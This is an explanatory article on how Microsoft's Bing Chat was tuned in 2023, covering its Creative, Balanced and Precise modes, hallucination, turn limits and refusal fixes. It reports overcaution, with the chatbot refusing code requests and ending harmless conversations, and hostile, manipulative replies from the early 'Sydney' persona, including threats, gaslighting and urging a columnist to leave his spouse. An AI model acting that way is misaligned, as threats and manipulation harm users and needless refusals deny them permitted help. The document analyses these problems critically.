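# Mikhail Parakhin on Bing Chat's Creative, Balanced and Precise modes and the tradeoffs in tuning them

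## Parakhin, Bing Chat and the three modes

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and renamed Copilot that November. From March 2023, users could choose one of three conversation modes: Creative, Balanced (the default) or Precise. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, spent much of the year explaining on Twitter (now X) how his team was adjusting the chatbot, often in replies of a sentence or two to individual users. The posts contain very little data, but they are a firsthand account written while he was running the product.

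Parakhin trained as a physicist in Russia and became chief technology officer of Yandex, the Russian search company. According to BetaKit's *Shopify taps Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as its new CTO*, he joined Microsoft in 2019 and rose to CEO of Advertising and Web Services, the post he held when Bing Chat appeared. In March 2024 Microsoft made Mustafa Suleyman, formerly of Google DeepMind, its head of AI and asked Parakhin to report to him. Parakhin stepped down a week later, and the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify hired him as its chief technology officer that year. On 19 October 2026, Scott (2026) reported in *Shopify CTO Mikhail Parakhin to depart after two years* that he was leaving that job to become an adviser to the company, which gave no reason. Shopify does not seem to want a successor. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Jean-Michel Lemieux rejoins Shopify after exec stint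 at Spellbook* that, according to a spokesperson, several senior leaders now share the duties and the company needs no single title for them.

### The launch and what went wrong

Microsoft opened the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited desktop preview, with a waitlist for everyone else. Microsoft (2023) said it combined a new OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT" with Bing's search results through a set of techniques called Prometheus. More than a million people soon joined the waitlist, according to ZDNET's *Microsoft's AI-powered Bing Chat now lets you choose 'precise' or 'creative' answers*. Endicott, in *Bing Chat can now switch between tones*, pointed out that even Microsoft's launch demonstration contained invented information. The chatbot then became notorious for replies such as "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which the software developer Simon Willison (2023)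 used as his headline in *Bing*. It also urged a New York Times columnist to leave his spouse. The columnist, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), wrote that he now worried less about factual errors than about such systems learning to influence people. Users came to call this erratic persona Sydney, after the chatbot's internal code name. Microsoft responded mostly by capping the length of conversations, Fortune (2023) reported, and the chatbot also began to decline questions it would have answered a week or two earlier.

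### How Bing Chat composed an answer

Parakhin's posts assume readers know some technical terms. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes by predicting one word after another. Likely text isn't necessarily true, and engineers call a made-up statement presented as fact a hallucination.

Microsoft's April document on its safeguards, *The new Bing* (2023), describes how Bing Chat supplemented what the model had learned in training. When a user sent a message, the system ran a web search and gave the model the message, the recent conversation, text from the top search results, and standing instructions hidden from the user. These instructions might include a line telling the model to communicate in the user's preferred language. The two main sources on the product use the word "prompt" differently.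 Parakhin used it for the hidden instructions, while Microsoft calls those the "metaprompt" and uses "prompt" for whatever the user types.

The search results were there to ground the answer, meaning that they should support the statements in it. The model could still add statements that the results did not support. In early evaluations, Microsoft found that these ungrounded answers might be more common for some kinds of request, including calculations, company earnings, exact dates and prices.

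A team can change how such a system behaves by rewriting the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or by training the model further. In fine-tuning, engineers train a finished model further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. The three modes drew on all of these methods, according to a reply by Parakhin that OnMSFT (2023) reprinted.

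### The rollout and its control group

In its review of the preview's first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said it was considering a toggle to give users more control over "the precision vs creativity of the answer". On 24 February Mike Davidson, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, announced in a post that some users would see the choice from that day. The Polish site CentrumXP (2023) reproduces the post with its date. Parakhin corrected Davidson, writing that the test would start the next day because the team had found a last-minute bug.

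The trade site Search Engine Roundtable (2023) covered the following days as they unfolded. On 28 February Parakhin said the team had been testing different versions of the selector, which he called the "tri-toggle", and had settled on a final one. On 1 March he announced that about 90% of users should now have it, adding that he preferred Creative and that Precise was "much more factual". In the same post, which MSPoweruser's *Microsoft* (2023) prints in full, he wrote that the other 10% were "still in the control group" and should start to see the selector that day. TechRadar (2023) reported the rollout as finished a day later.

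A control group is a set of users who don't get a change, so that the team can compare them with users who do. Comparing this week's users with last week's is less reliable, because other things change between the two weeks. In late February, for example, version v96 of Bing Chat reached all users just before the selector was released, and Parakhin credited v96 with fewer unexplained refusals and fewer hallucinations. A user who found the chatbot better on 1 March than a week earlier could not have known whether v96 or the new modes were responsible. The held-back tenth presumably had v96 too, since Parakhin had declared it "fully in production", and lacked only the selector. Any difference between the two groups that was too large for chance would then be due to the selector.

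Around 1 March, many users saw a "Something went wrong" message. TechRadar linked it to the version that introduced the mode selector, while Parakhin, in a post that OnMSFT carried, blamed five factors related to increased load on the service. If users without the selector saw the error just as often, the selector is unlikely to have caused it.

This comparison is reliable only if users are assigned to the groups at random. If Microsoft had given the selector first to its keenest users, they might have held longer conversations and complained more even without it, and the comparison could not have separated the selector's effect from differences between users. Asked in June 2023 how his team picked the accounts that got a new feature early, Parakhin answered, "Random - always purely random, otherwise we would introduce biases" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft*, 2023). He was speaking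 about a later rollout, but "always" suggests that the March control group was random too.

Even a well-run comparison of this kind can show only what happens when people are given a choice of modes, such as whether they come back more often or abandon fewer conversations. It cannot show that Precise makes fewer errors than Creative, because users picked their own mode and brought different questions to each. Someone checking a company's earnings would run into different errors from someone asking for a poem, whichever mode they used. To compare the modes themselves, the team would have had to assign them at random or put the same questions to all three. Parakhin may have based his "much more factual" claim on tests like that, but he mentions none in the post and gives no figure.

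### Two descriptions of the same modes

The selector showed users a one-line description of each mode. On 16 March 2023, two weeks after the rollout, Parakhin posted his own descriptions, which he called the team's "current thinking". Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) printed both sets.

| Mode | Microsoft's on-screen text | Parakhin, 16 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
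| Creative | "original and imaginative, creating surprise and entertainment for you" | for generating new content; longer, more expressive, slower |
| Balanced | "reasonable and coherent, balancing accuracy and creativity in conversation" | for the most common tasks, such as search; "maximum speed" |
| Precise | "factual and concise, prioritizing accuracy and relevancy for you" | "most factual, minimizing conjectures" |

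Microsoft's on-screen text describes only the character of the answers, while Parakhin also explains what a mode is for and how fast it runs. This matters most for Balanced, because its name and on-screen description make it sound like a compromise between the other two. Microsoft described it the same way in the blog post that introduced the "chat tones": Precise gave shorter answers, Creative longer ones, and Balanced was "somewhere in-between". According to Parakhin, Balanced has the advantage of speed, which users could not have learned from the screen. Search Engine Roundtable therefore told readers who wanted the fastest responses to choose Balanced.

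His list also omits a task and a speed for Precise, though "maximum speed" for Balanced implies that Precise was no faster. It doesn't include the reason Creative was slower either. Longer answers may be part of the reason, since a model that writes word by word needs more time to produce them, but the modes also used different models.

An early trial by a reporter only partly matched the descriptions of the modes. For Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’*, the reporter asked the chatbot in each mode for its opinion on bears, and the answers fit the labels. Precise disclaimed personal opinions and listed a few facts. Balanced called bears fascinating before giving facts, and Creative did the same at greater length and mentioned the Chicago Bears football team. But when the reporter asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, Precise wrote a short one, while Balanced and Creative, the mode for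 new content, only outlined how one might write it. The trial shows that the modes didn't always match their labels, but these were single attempts, and a language model can answer the same request differently the next time, so they are weak evidence of how the modes usually behaved.

Early reactions were also a poor guide to which mode people would use. In March TechRadar thought Creative would probably be the favourite, though it suspected that novelty was part of the appeal. By November Parakhin estimated in a post that "maybe 60-70%" of users were on Balanced and about 15% on each of the other two, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). He noted that Balanced was both the fastest mode and the default, but his figures don't show how many people chose it for its speed and how many never changed the setting.

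### How the posts survive

Parakhin's Twitter account became a main source of news about Bing Chat, often ahead of Microsoft's own blog. When Microsoft published its official post on the modes, Neowin, a technology news site, remarked that it had already covered them. Gizmodo warned its readers not to be fooled by the account's "empty avatar and no user bio". News sites were unsure how to introduce Parakhin, calling him "the CEO of Bing" in one story and a "Microsoft employee" in another, and MSPoweruser misspelled his name.

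Most of what Parakhin wrote is now easiest to find where others quoted it. Search Engine Roundtable, OnMSFT and Neowin published short news stories quoting his posts as they appeared. These stories are generally reliable for the wording and date of the posts, but less so for their meaning, which the reporters often had to guess. When Parakhin promised in April 2023 that an update called v98 would reduce "disengagements", TechRadar's *Microsoft just made your ChatGPT-powered Bing experience less frustrating* (2023) introduced its explanation of the word with "I assume".

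Replies lose more than announcements when they are copied, because half of the exchange is missing. On 24 February 2023, Willison saved one of Parakhin's best-known posts, which begins "Hallucinations = creativity", on his blog. Its second sentence starts with "It", and Willison (2023) had to add "[Bing]" so that readers could tell what Parakhin meant. Willison kept collecting Parakhin's posts after Parakhin left Microsoft. In one from April 2025, Parakhin recalls that the Bing team first meant to show users the profiles its memory feature had built of them, but hid the profiles when people took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

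The largest single collection of Parakhin's remarks is a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen under *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Gwern gathered dozens of remarks from February and early March 2023 and observed that, judging by the view counts, hardly anyone seemed to have noticed them. Gwern also makes a hostile argument in the comment about how Microsoft had trained the model, so the quotations and the inferences deserve different degrees of trust. The comment opens with an anonymous tip that the model was not GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. The tip was wrong, because Microsoft confirmed in its April document that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, which the company had been working with for months before GPT-4's public release.

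## Creativity against hallucination

The mode selector was a response to a problem that Parakhin described in February 2023, shortly before the selector's release. In a post that Gwern collected, he wrote that his team could make Bing Chat "very interesting and creative" or "very grounded", but that it was "super-hard to get both". He called this a new dichotomy that few people were discussing.

He soon came back to it, writing "hallucinations = creativity". In the post, which Willison (2023) saved, he explained that the model tries to produce the most probable continuation of a text from all the data it has. Very often the result is correct, but sometimes "people have never produced continuations like this". Such continuations are welcome in a poem but worrying in an earnings summary. The model produces both in the same way, so training it to avoid unfamiliar continuations will probably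 remove some of the good ones too.

Equating creativity with hallucination is too simple, though. A chatbot can be wrong without being creative, for instance when it copies an error from a web page. Parakhin acknowledged in the same post that search results are sometimes incorrect. A chatbot can also be dull without being more accurate. When a user complained that Bing's jokes had almost no variety, Parakhin replied that the problem was in the model itself and that only gradual improvement would fix it.

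### A less confident tone

Parakhin wrote that the team could clamp down on hallucinations, but the result was "super-boring". The chatbot then answered "I don't know" all the time or only read out what was in the search results. He thought the missing piece was the tone of voice, because "it shouldn't sound so confident in those situations".

Changing the chatbot's tone affects how it presents its guesses but doesn't stop it from making them. If it makes 100 statements that each have a 60% chance of being true, about 40 will be false whether it states them flatly or adds "I think". Hedging helps readers decide what to check only if the chatbot hedges its weak statements more than its strong ones.

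An answer Willison got from Bing that month shows why tone matters. In *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), he describes asking who would win a debate on AI ethics between him and the blogger Andy Baio. Bing listed three questions the two men had supposedly raised. Willison thought the answer was very good overall, but he didn't believe either of them had ever raised the third question. It appeared in the same list and tone as the other two, so only someone who knew their work could have spotted it. Willison also doubted that search results could remove the problem entirely, since summarising a page already means writing something new. Around the same time, Parakhin announced that v96 of the prompt would bring "changes in the tone of voice", but he didn't say whether the chatbot would sound less sure of itself.

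Parakhin discussed made-up answers again in January 2024, after a user reported inaccurate results from Bing with the search plugin switched off. He acknowledged that the model could be "making things up" in that case. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft explains why do LLMs hallucinate and make up answers* (2024) quotes only those three words. It paraphrases him as saying that a model without web results relies on what it learned in training, which may be wrong. This fits his 2023 account, since without search results the chatbot has nothing to read out and can only guess or admit that it doesn't know.

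### Temperature

When Parakhin described the dichotomy, a follower asked whether he would let users choose the temperature. This is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The model first gives every candidate word a score, z. The system then converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where p_i is the probability of word i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. With three candidates that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are as follows (rounded, so some rows add up to slightly more than 100%).

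| Temperature | Word scoring 2 | Word scoring 1 | Word scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Raising the temperature shifts a model's choices from the most likely word toward less likely ones, which is why people often treat temperature as a creativity control. The French AI company Mistral recommends high values to developers for brainstorming and fiction, but warns that they can reduce accuracy.

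But temperature never changes the order of the candidates. If the three words are years and the model scores a false one highest, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the false answer from 67% to 87%. When the most probable continuation is false, a lower temperature makes the chatbot repeat the mistake more consistently.

Temperature is also a weak control on creativity. Max Peeperkorn, Dan Brown and two colleagues had a model write stories at different temperatures. Higher settings made the stories only slightly more novel and moderately less coherent, according to a University of Waterloo news page about their 2024 conference paper. A low setting is not always the cautious choice with newer models, which write a hidden draft before they answer. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026), Google now tells users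 of Gemini 3 to leave the temperature at 1.0 because a lower value can trap the draft in a loop and make the model's maths worse.

### What the switch changed

Parakhin told the follower, "Not the temperature, exactly", but said the team was adding such a control at that moment. On 1 March 2023, as the selector was reaching most users, someone else reminded him that he had ruled out temperature and asked what the switch changed. He answered, "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc.", a reply that OnMSFT reprinted.

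A mode was therefore a bundle of changes, and comparing modes can't show which change made the difference. If Precise made fewer errors than Creative, the cause could have been its training, its hidden instructions, something covered by "etc." or even the length of its answers. Suppose every factual statement has a 5% chance of being false in either mode. An answer with ten statements then has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 14% for an answer with three. Users would find the shorter answers much more reliable, although each statement was just as likely to be false. To separate the causes, the team would have had to change one part at a time, for example by running Creative's model with Precise's prompt. Parakhin mentions no such test in these posts.

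Gwern drew two further conclusions from Parakhin's wording. One was that Microsoft might not have used RLHF on Bing Chat at all until about March. Gwern asked why Parakhin would otherwise have singled out "RLHFed models" when explaining a large change in behaviour. But Parakhin had been asked what the switch changed, so his answer describes how the modes differed. "Differently fine-tuned and RLHFed" most naturally means that the models had received different versions of both kinds of training, and it leaves open what Microsoft had done before.

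Gwern also argued that Microsoft was relying on something like temperature for safety, as a company might if it had skipped RLHF, even though the same comment includes Parakhin's denial. Gwern later added better evidence, a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot built on a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. The report makes Gwern's conclusion more plausible, but the passages Gwern quotes don't specify what kind of training was missing.

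The other conclusion came in mid-March, after a forum user pointed out that Parakhin had denied that the modes were just temperature settings. Gwern replied that Parakhin had earlier identified temperature with creativity, and so had apparently "completely flipped his position". The posts don't support this. Parakhin had equated creativity with hallucination, which is a claim about what the model writes, and he had already denied in February that the control was temperature. The word "exactly" does leave room for temperature to have been one factor, and his equation of creativity with hallucination is easy to misread. Gwern also suggested that Creative might use a different model, or might draft several answers and keep the most creative. Parakhin had already confirmed in his reply of 1 March that the models differed.

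### A test of the three modes

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, put the same questions to all three modes, so the comparison isn't affected by users asking each mode different things. Between July and September 2023 they asked in Japanese whether each of 30 dietary supplements worked against each of six conditions, such as diabetes and joint pain. They put each of these 180 questions to each mode once. Two physicians classified every answer as "effective", "uncertain" or "ineffective" and compared it with their own assessment of the published evidence.

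| Mode | Answered "effective" | Answered "uncertain" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 29.4% | 47.2% | 36.1% |
| Balanced | 47.8% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| Precise | 45.0% | 30.6% | 31.7% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point advantage for Precise to a 14-point advantage for Creative. They do not support Parakhin's claim that Precise was "much more factual", but supplements are a narrow subject and the study is too small to rule out a modest advantage for Precise.

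The modes differed much more clearly in caution, and Precise, despite its name, was less cautious than Creative. The physicians judged a supplement effective in only three of the 180 cases. Precise answered "effective" 81 times, so at least 78 of those answers were wrong. Creative answered "effective" 53 times, and at least 50 of those answers were wrong.

Precise may have done badly because it stuck to its sources. Across the three modes, almost three quarters of the pages the chatbot cited were blogs, shops and other unverified sites. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a supplement seller's page gives an answer that is grounded but false, which is the weakness Parakhin had noted in February. About one answer in ten also cited a page that did not support the claim, but Liu and colleagues give this figure only for the three modes together. The chatbot's tone was also often the reverse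 of what Parakhin wanted. It tended to be assertive when it endorsed a supplement and vague when the evidence was against one.

Liu and colleagues attribute Creative's slightly higher score to a higher temperature and state that all three modes shared one model. Parakhin, who was in a better position to know, contradicts the claim about a shared model in his reply, at least for March. The difference in accuracy may be due to chance, so it doesn't need an explanation.

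Precise behaved differently in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, which tested five chatbots on a questionnaire about social situations. The researchers noticed that Precise tended not to commit to a single option, which is closer to the constant "I don't know" that Parakhin complained about. This may be because a web search finds many pages recommending a supplement, but few that settle how to behave towards a colleague.

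### Why models guess

Parakhin treated the tradeoff as something his team had discovered by accident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain part of it in general terms in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they end up favouring those that guess when unsure.

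Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model with confidence c in its answer has an expected score of c − 3(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 75%. Adding a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question. Their argument is about benchmarks, but Microsoft also trained Bing Chat on human ratings. The argument would apply to those ratings too if the raters marked down "I don't know", as Parakhin's "super-boring" comment suggests they might have.

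Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come close to proving Parakhin's equation, under strong assumptions. They define "innovation" as the probability that a model produces statements not in its training data. They assume that everything in the training data is true, so every false statement must be an innovation. They also assume that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. If at most one unseen statement in a thousand is true, on average at least 99.9% of the model's innovation consists of falsehoods.

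The theory depends most on the last assumption, which suits some subjects much better than others. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, but it can often add two numbers it has never seen together. Under the theory, anything outside the facts is also a hallucination, so a good short story would count as one. The theory doesn't show that a chatbot has to hallucinate, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI points out in its article *Why language models hallucinate*.

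*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measures the drawback of abstaining, using four models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results before and after this check. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

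| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Each model lost far fewer right answers than wrong ones. But GPT-5 went from declining one question in 14 to declining almost half, which is roughly the experience Parakhin called boring. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the same check improved results at every penalty they tried. This included a penalty of zero, where they told the model to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Users can give a system similar information through a mode selector, because choosing Precise indicates that errors matter more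 to them.

Newer models still strike this balance very differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall, deducting points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. In the October 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, so it declined to answer or only partly answered more than a third of the questions.

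### Sydney's personality

In an April 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, Parakhin said that the character of Sydney, the chatbot's early persona, "wasn't by accident". He said the team had put a lot of effort into shaping it, drawing on his experience with Alice, Yandex's digital assistant, which he had worked on. They had learned that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because "that draws people in". He claimed only that Sydney's behaviour had not emerged entirely by itself, not that he had designed all of it.

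Parakhin's memory of how early users reacted doesn't quite match what he wrote at the time. In February 2023 he posted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In the interview he recalled that early users, in India, had complained that the chatbot was gaslighting them. Willison also found a public support thread from November 2022 in which a user reported a very similar conversation, although Willison suspected nobody on the relevant teams had seen it.

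The interview is consistent with Parakhin's taste in 2023, when he preferred Creative and found heavily grounded answers dull. It also suggests that he used "creative" to mean both new content and an entertaining manner. New content carries a risk of error because the model may have nothing to support it. An entertaining manner need not make an answer less accurate, since a chatbot can joke while reporting a correct earnings figure. If the team judged grounded versions partly by how well they held people's attention, part of the reason it was "super-hard to get both" may have been the chatbot's personality.

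## Refusals, ended conversations and length limits

On 17 February 2023, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

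Microsoft introduced the cap because of a fault in long conversations. In its review of the first week, it reported that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. In one of the replies that Gwern collected, Parakhin blamed a "tagging issue" that left the model "confused who said what".

The model receives all its input, from the hidden instructions to the latest message, as one running text, with tags marking where each part starts and who wrote it. If the tags are unclear, the model has to infer whose turn it is mostly from the wording, and it still has to produce a likely continuation, which after a long argument is more argument. In the worst cases, Parakhin wrote in a post that Willison saved, the model "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying". He told users to refresh because an empty conversation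 contains no argument to continue.

His explanation accounts better for how a quarrel continued than for how it began. Microsoft named a second cause, the model's tendency to sometimes answer in the user's own tone, which clearer tags would not necessarily change.

### From five turns to thirty

When someone described the cap as "a fix of a sort", Parakhin agreed that it was "Not the best way—just the fastest". The cap prevented quarrels by cutting off every long conversation, including harmless ones. He then polled his followers on whether to keep the limits, raise them to six turns and 60 a day, or go further. Of the 64 voters, 94% wanted more than six and nobody wanted to keep five. People who follow a Bing executive on Twitter are probably heavier users than most, and Parakhin said that most use was one to three turns.

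He thought six turns would be possible soon, but much longer sessions raised another problem. People changed the subject partway through, and the model continued with the old one. The system would have to call a model a second time to detect the change. Microsoft was short of computing capacity, so longer chats for people already in the preview would have meant a longer wait for people on the waiting list. If the check needed a tenth of the computing that an answer needs, for example, the same machines could handle about 9% fewer messages.

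Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day within days, and the daily limit reached 100 by 24 February. That day Parakhin announced that a new tagging system had rolled out fully. He told a user that it "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context", in a reply reprinted in gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). When Microsoft allowed eight turns per session about a week later, gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* took this as a sign that the tagging worked. That is a reasonable guess, but Microsoft was also under pressure from users and gave no count of hostile replies before and after the change.

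The limit rose to 10, 15 and 20 turns, then to 30 per conversation and 300 per day on 1 June, according to Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023) reported that some users still wanted 40 or 50 for work such as research papers. Parakhin answered on 22 September, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously." He said he used the chatbot for paper research all the time and never came close.

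"Nobody" cannot be literally true if people were asking for more. Microsoft's February figure also suggests that a few conversations were very long. If the company counted messages from both sides, 50 messages are 25 turns, so around 1% of the early conversations approached or exceeded 30 turns. Some of those came from people testing how the chatbot would behave, and the share may well have shrunk by September.

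By then the limit had a different purpose, which Parakhin described as mainly to slow down bots and remind people to start afresh when they changed the subject. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) printed the full post, in which he added that the system could handle changes of subject automatically, but only with "an extra model call", which would make it slower. Seven months after the cap began, his team had fixed the confusion over speakers but still relied on users to handle changes of subject.

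### Versions 96 and 98

Along with the cap, Microsoft made Bing Chat stop conversations about certain subjects. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, the chatbot replied with some version of "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation".

A refusal could come from the model, which followed hidden instructions, or from classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which Microsoft ran on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. When a classifier flagged something as potentially harmful, the system could withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. A harmless question could also trigger a refusal, and the message on the screen did not show which part of the system had caused it.

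Parakhin's first fix was v96, which he said "relaxes some constraints". He expected it around 23 February, but it reached all users on the 28th. Some press reports treated it and the mode selector as one release, though Schwartz, in *Microsoft Bing Chat launches quality improvements*, correctly reported that the selector was not yet live.

Parakhin credited v96 with fewer unexplained refusals and fewer hallucinations. Both can decrease together while a team is fixing mistaken refusals, such as when the search results contain the answer but the chatbot declines to give it, because answering in those cases doesn't reduce accuracy. Once those mistakes are gone, the tradeoff he had described that month becomes hard to avoid, because a chatbot that declines less often has more chances to make something up. Parakhin gave no figures for either improvement, so nobody outside Microsoft could tell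 how close v96 was to that point.

In March, Parakhin posted that the team wanted "to keep relaxing constraints in every mode" but would start with Balanced, where it was also investigating unexplained delays (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft To Relax Bing Chat Limits On Balanced Mode Before Other Modes*, 2023). Starting there made sense if most users were already on Balanced, as he estimated they were that November. It also meant that people who had chosen Creative for its freedom would wait longer for looser rules.

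Prompt v98 followed on 5 April, in two stages. In a post that Neowin (2023) reprinted, Parakhin wrote that the first stage would bring a "big reduction" in cases where Bing Chat "refuses to create something (write code, for example)", and that the second would reduce disengagement. Requests for code had little to do with the conversations that had embarrassed Microsoft in February, so these refusals suggest that some of the restrictions were much too broad. Parakhin did not say which restrictions caused them.

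### What "more than 3x" measured

Disengagement was worse for users than an ordinary refusal. They could rephrase a refused question, but when the chatbot ended the conversation, they had to start a new one without the earlier context. In April, Microsoft acknowledged in its *Bing Preview Release Notes* that the chatbot sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily and said this should now happen less often.

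On 25 April Parakhin announced a further improvement, "reducing the most egregious category by more than 3x", and posted a chart with it. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) explained disengagement as the chatbot treating a task as complete when it is still open. In a post that the same article reproduces, Parakhin defined it differently, as cases when Bing says "I can't continue this conversation" or something similar "without obvious reason". The site asked him which category had improved and got no answer. Microsoft's notes for that week confirmed changes to "some of the most egregious scenarios" but contained no figures.

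Without knowing the category's size, readers can infer little from the figure about how often conversations ended. Cutting a category to a third of its size lowers the total by two thirds of the category's share. If the category made up 40% of the conversations Bing ended without reason, the total would fall by about 27%. If it made up 10%, the total would fall by about 7%, and users might not notice.

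Parakhin also published no baseline, so even if the total did fall by 27%, we can't tell how common the problem was before or after. If Bing had been wrongly ending one conversation in ten, it would still be wrongly ending about one in 14, a serious fault in a product. If the rate had been one in a thousand, few people would have encountered the problem even before the fall.

The announcement also covers only one kind of error, wrongly ended conversations. A team can reduce these by making the system less likely to end any conversation, including those it should end. If a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for risk and ends those above 0.5, raising the threshold to 0.8 would spare many harmless conversations but let some harmful ones continue. A better classifier would spare the harmless ones without letting more harmful ones through. Either change could produce Parakhin's 3x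 reduction, and telling them apart would require the number of harmful conversations that the system failed to stop. Microsoft did measure harmful content, by having one program play the user and GPT-4 label the resulting conversations, but Parakhin's post doesn't give that number.

### Testing on the public

Parakhin wrote that his team had only recently discovered the trouble with long conversations, which was why it was important "to iterate together with real users, not in the lab!" Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* also said that internal testing would not typically find long, intricate sessions, and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told the New York Times columnist that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

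Microsoft's simulated conversations started from templates written by its experts, so they covered the kinds of trouble those experts had thought of. Parakhin said that the team also had the chatbot attack itself, but that it was "not as creative as users" and "very nice by default". The public preview exposed the fault within days, and the new tagging was in place 17 days after the launch.

But Scott's "impossible" is too strong, because any patient tester could hold a hostile conversation of 15 turns. Parakhin said the team had concentrated on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues before the launch, so it is more likely that nobody had tested long arguments enough.

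Real users had apparently met the problem before. In the support thread of November 2022, a user in India reported that Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed", though Mollman noted that Fortune could not independently confirm the exchange. The support agent asked whether this was a Bing issue. Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", according to Semafor. Parakhin, who had written that nobody complained, later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Microsoft defended itself by saying that the Indian tests used earlier models, but the complaint still counts against Parakhin's method, because testing with real users works only if their reports reach someone who can act on them.

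Gwern accused Parakhin of a "patch mindset" from the 1990s, when software companies shipped insecure products and fixed each hole as someone found it. Parakhin had given some grounds for this by complaining that his team would never ship improvements if it kept stopping to close loopholes. Gwern thought patching works for ordinary software but doesn't remove the cause of a model's behaviour, and that Microsoft should have trained the model properly first.

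OpenAI's warning that the model needed more training gives this view some support. Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman reported the warning in *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom* (Wall Street Journal, 13 June 2023). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called it prescient. The Journal's sources were unnamed, and its article described the companies as partners who also competed for customers, so OpenAI's side had reasons to present itself as the careful one. Still, OpenAI had warned of inaccurate and bizarre responses, and Bing Chat produced both.

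The warning does not show whether more training would have been enough. Further training might have made the model less inclined to match a user's anger, but the tagging fault lay at least partly in how Microsoft's system presented the conversation to the model. Microsoft could also have done both, training the model further and then opening a small preview. The later refusals support Gwern's argument more strongly. Microsoft imposed its restrictions hurriedly in mid-February, and Parakhin was still repairing their side effects in late April.

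### Later work on over-refusal

Researchers now call this problem over-refusal, meaning that a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to the training examples. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse when it sees wording common in those requests, even if that wording is harmless. If many of the harmful examples asked for a script, the model might start refusing ordinary requests for code. It is unknown whether this happened in Bing Chat.

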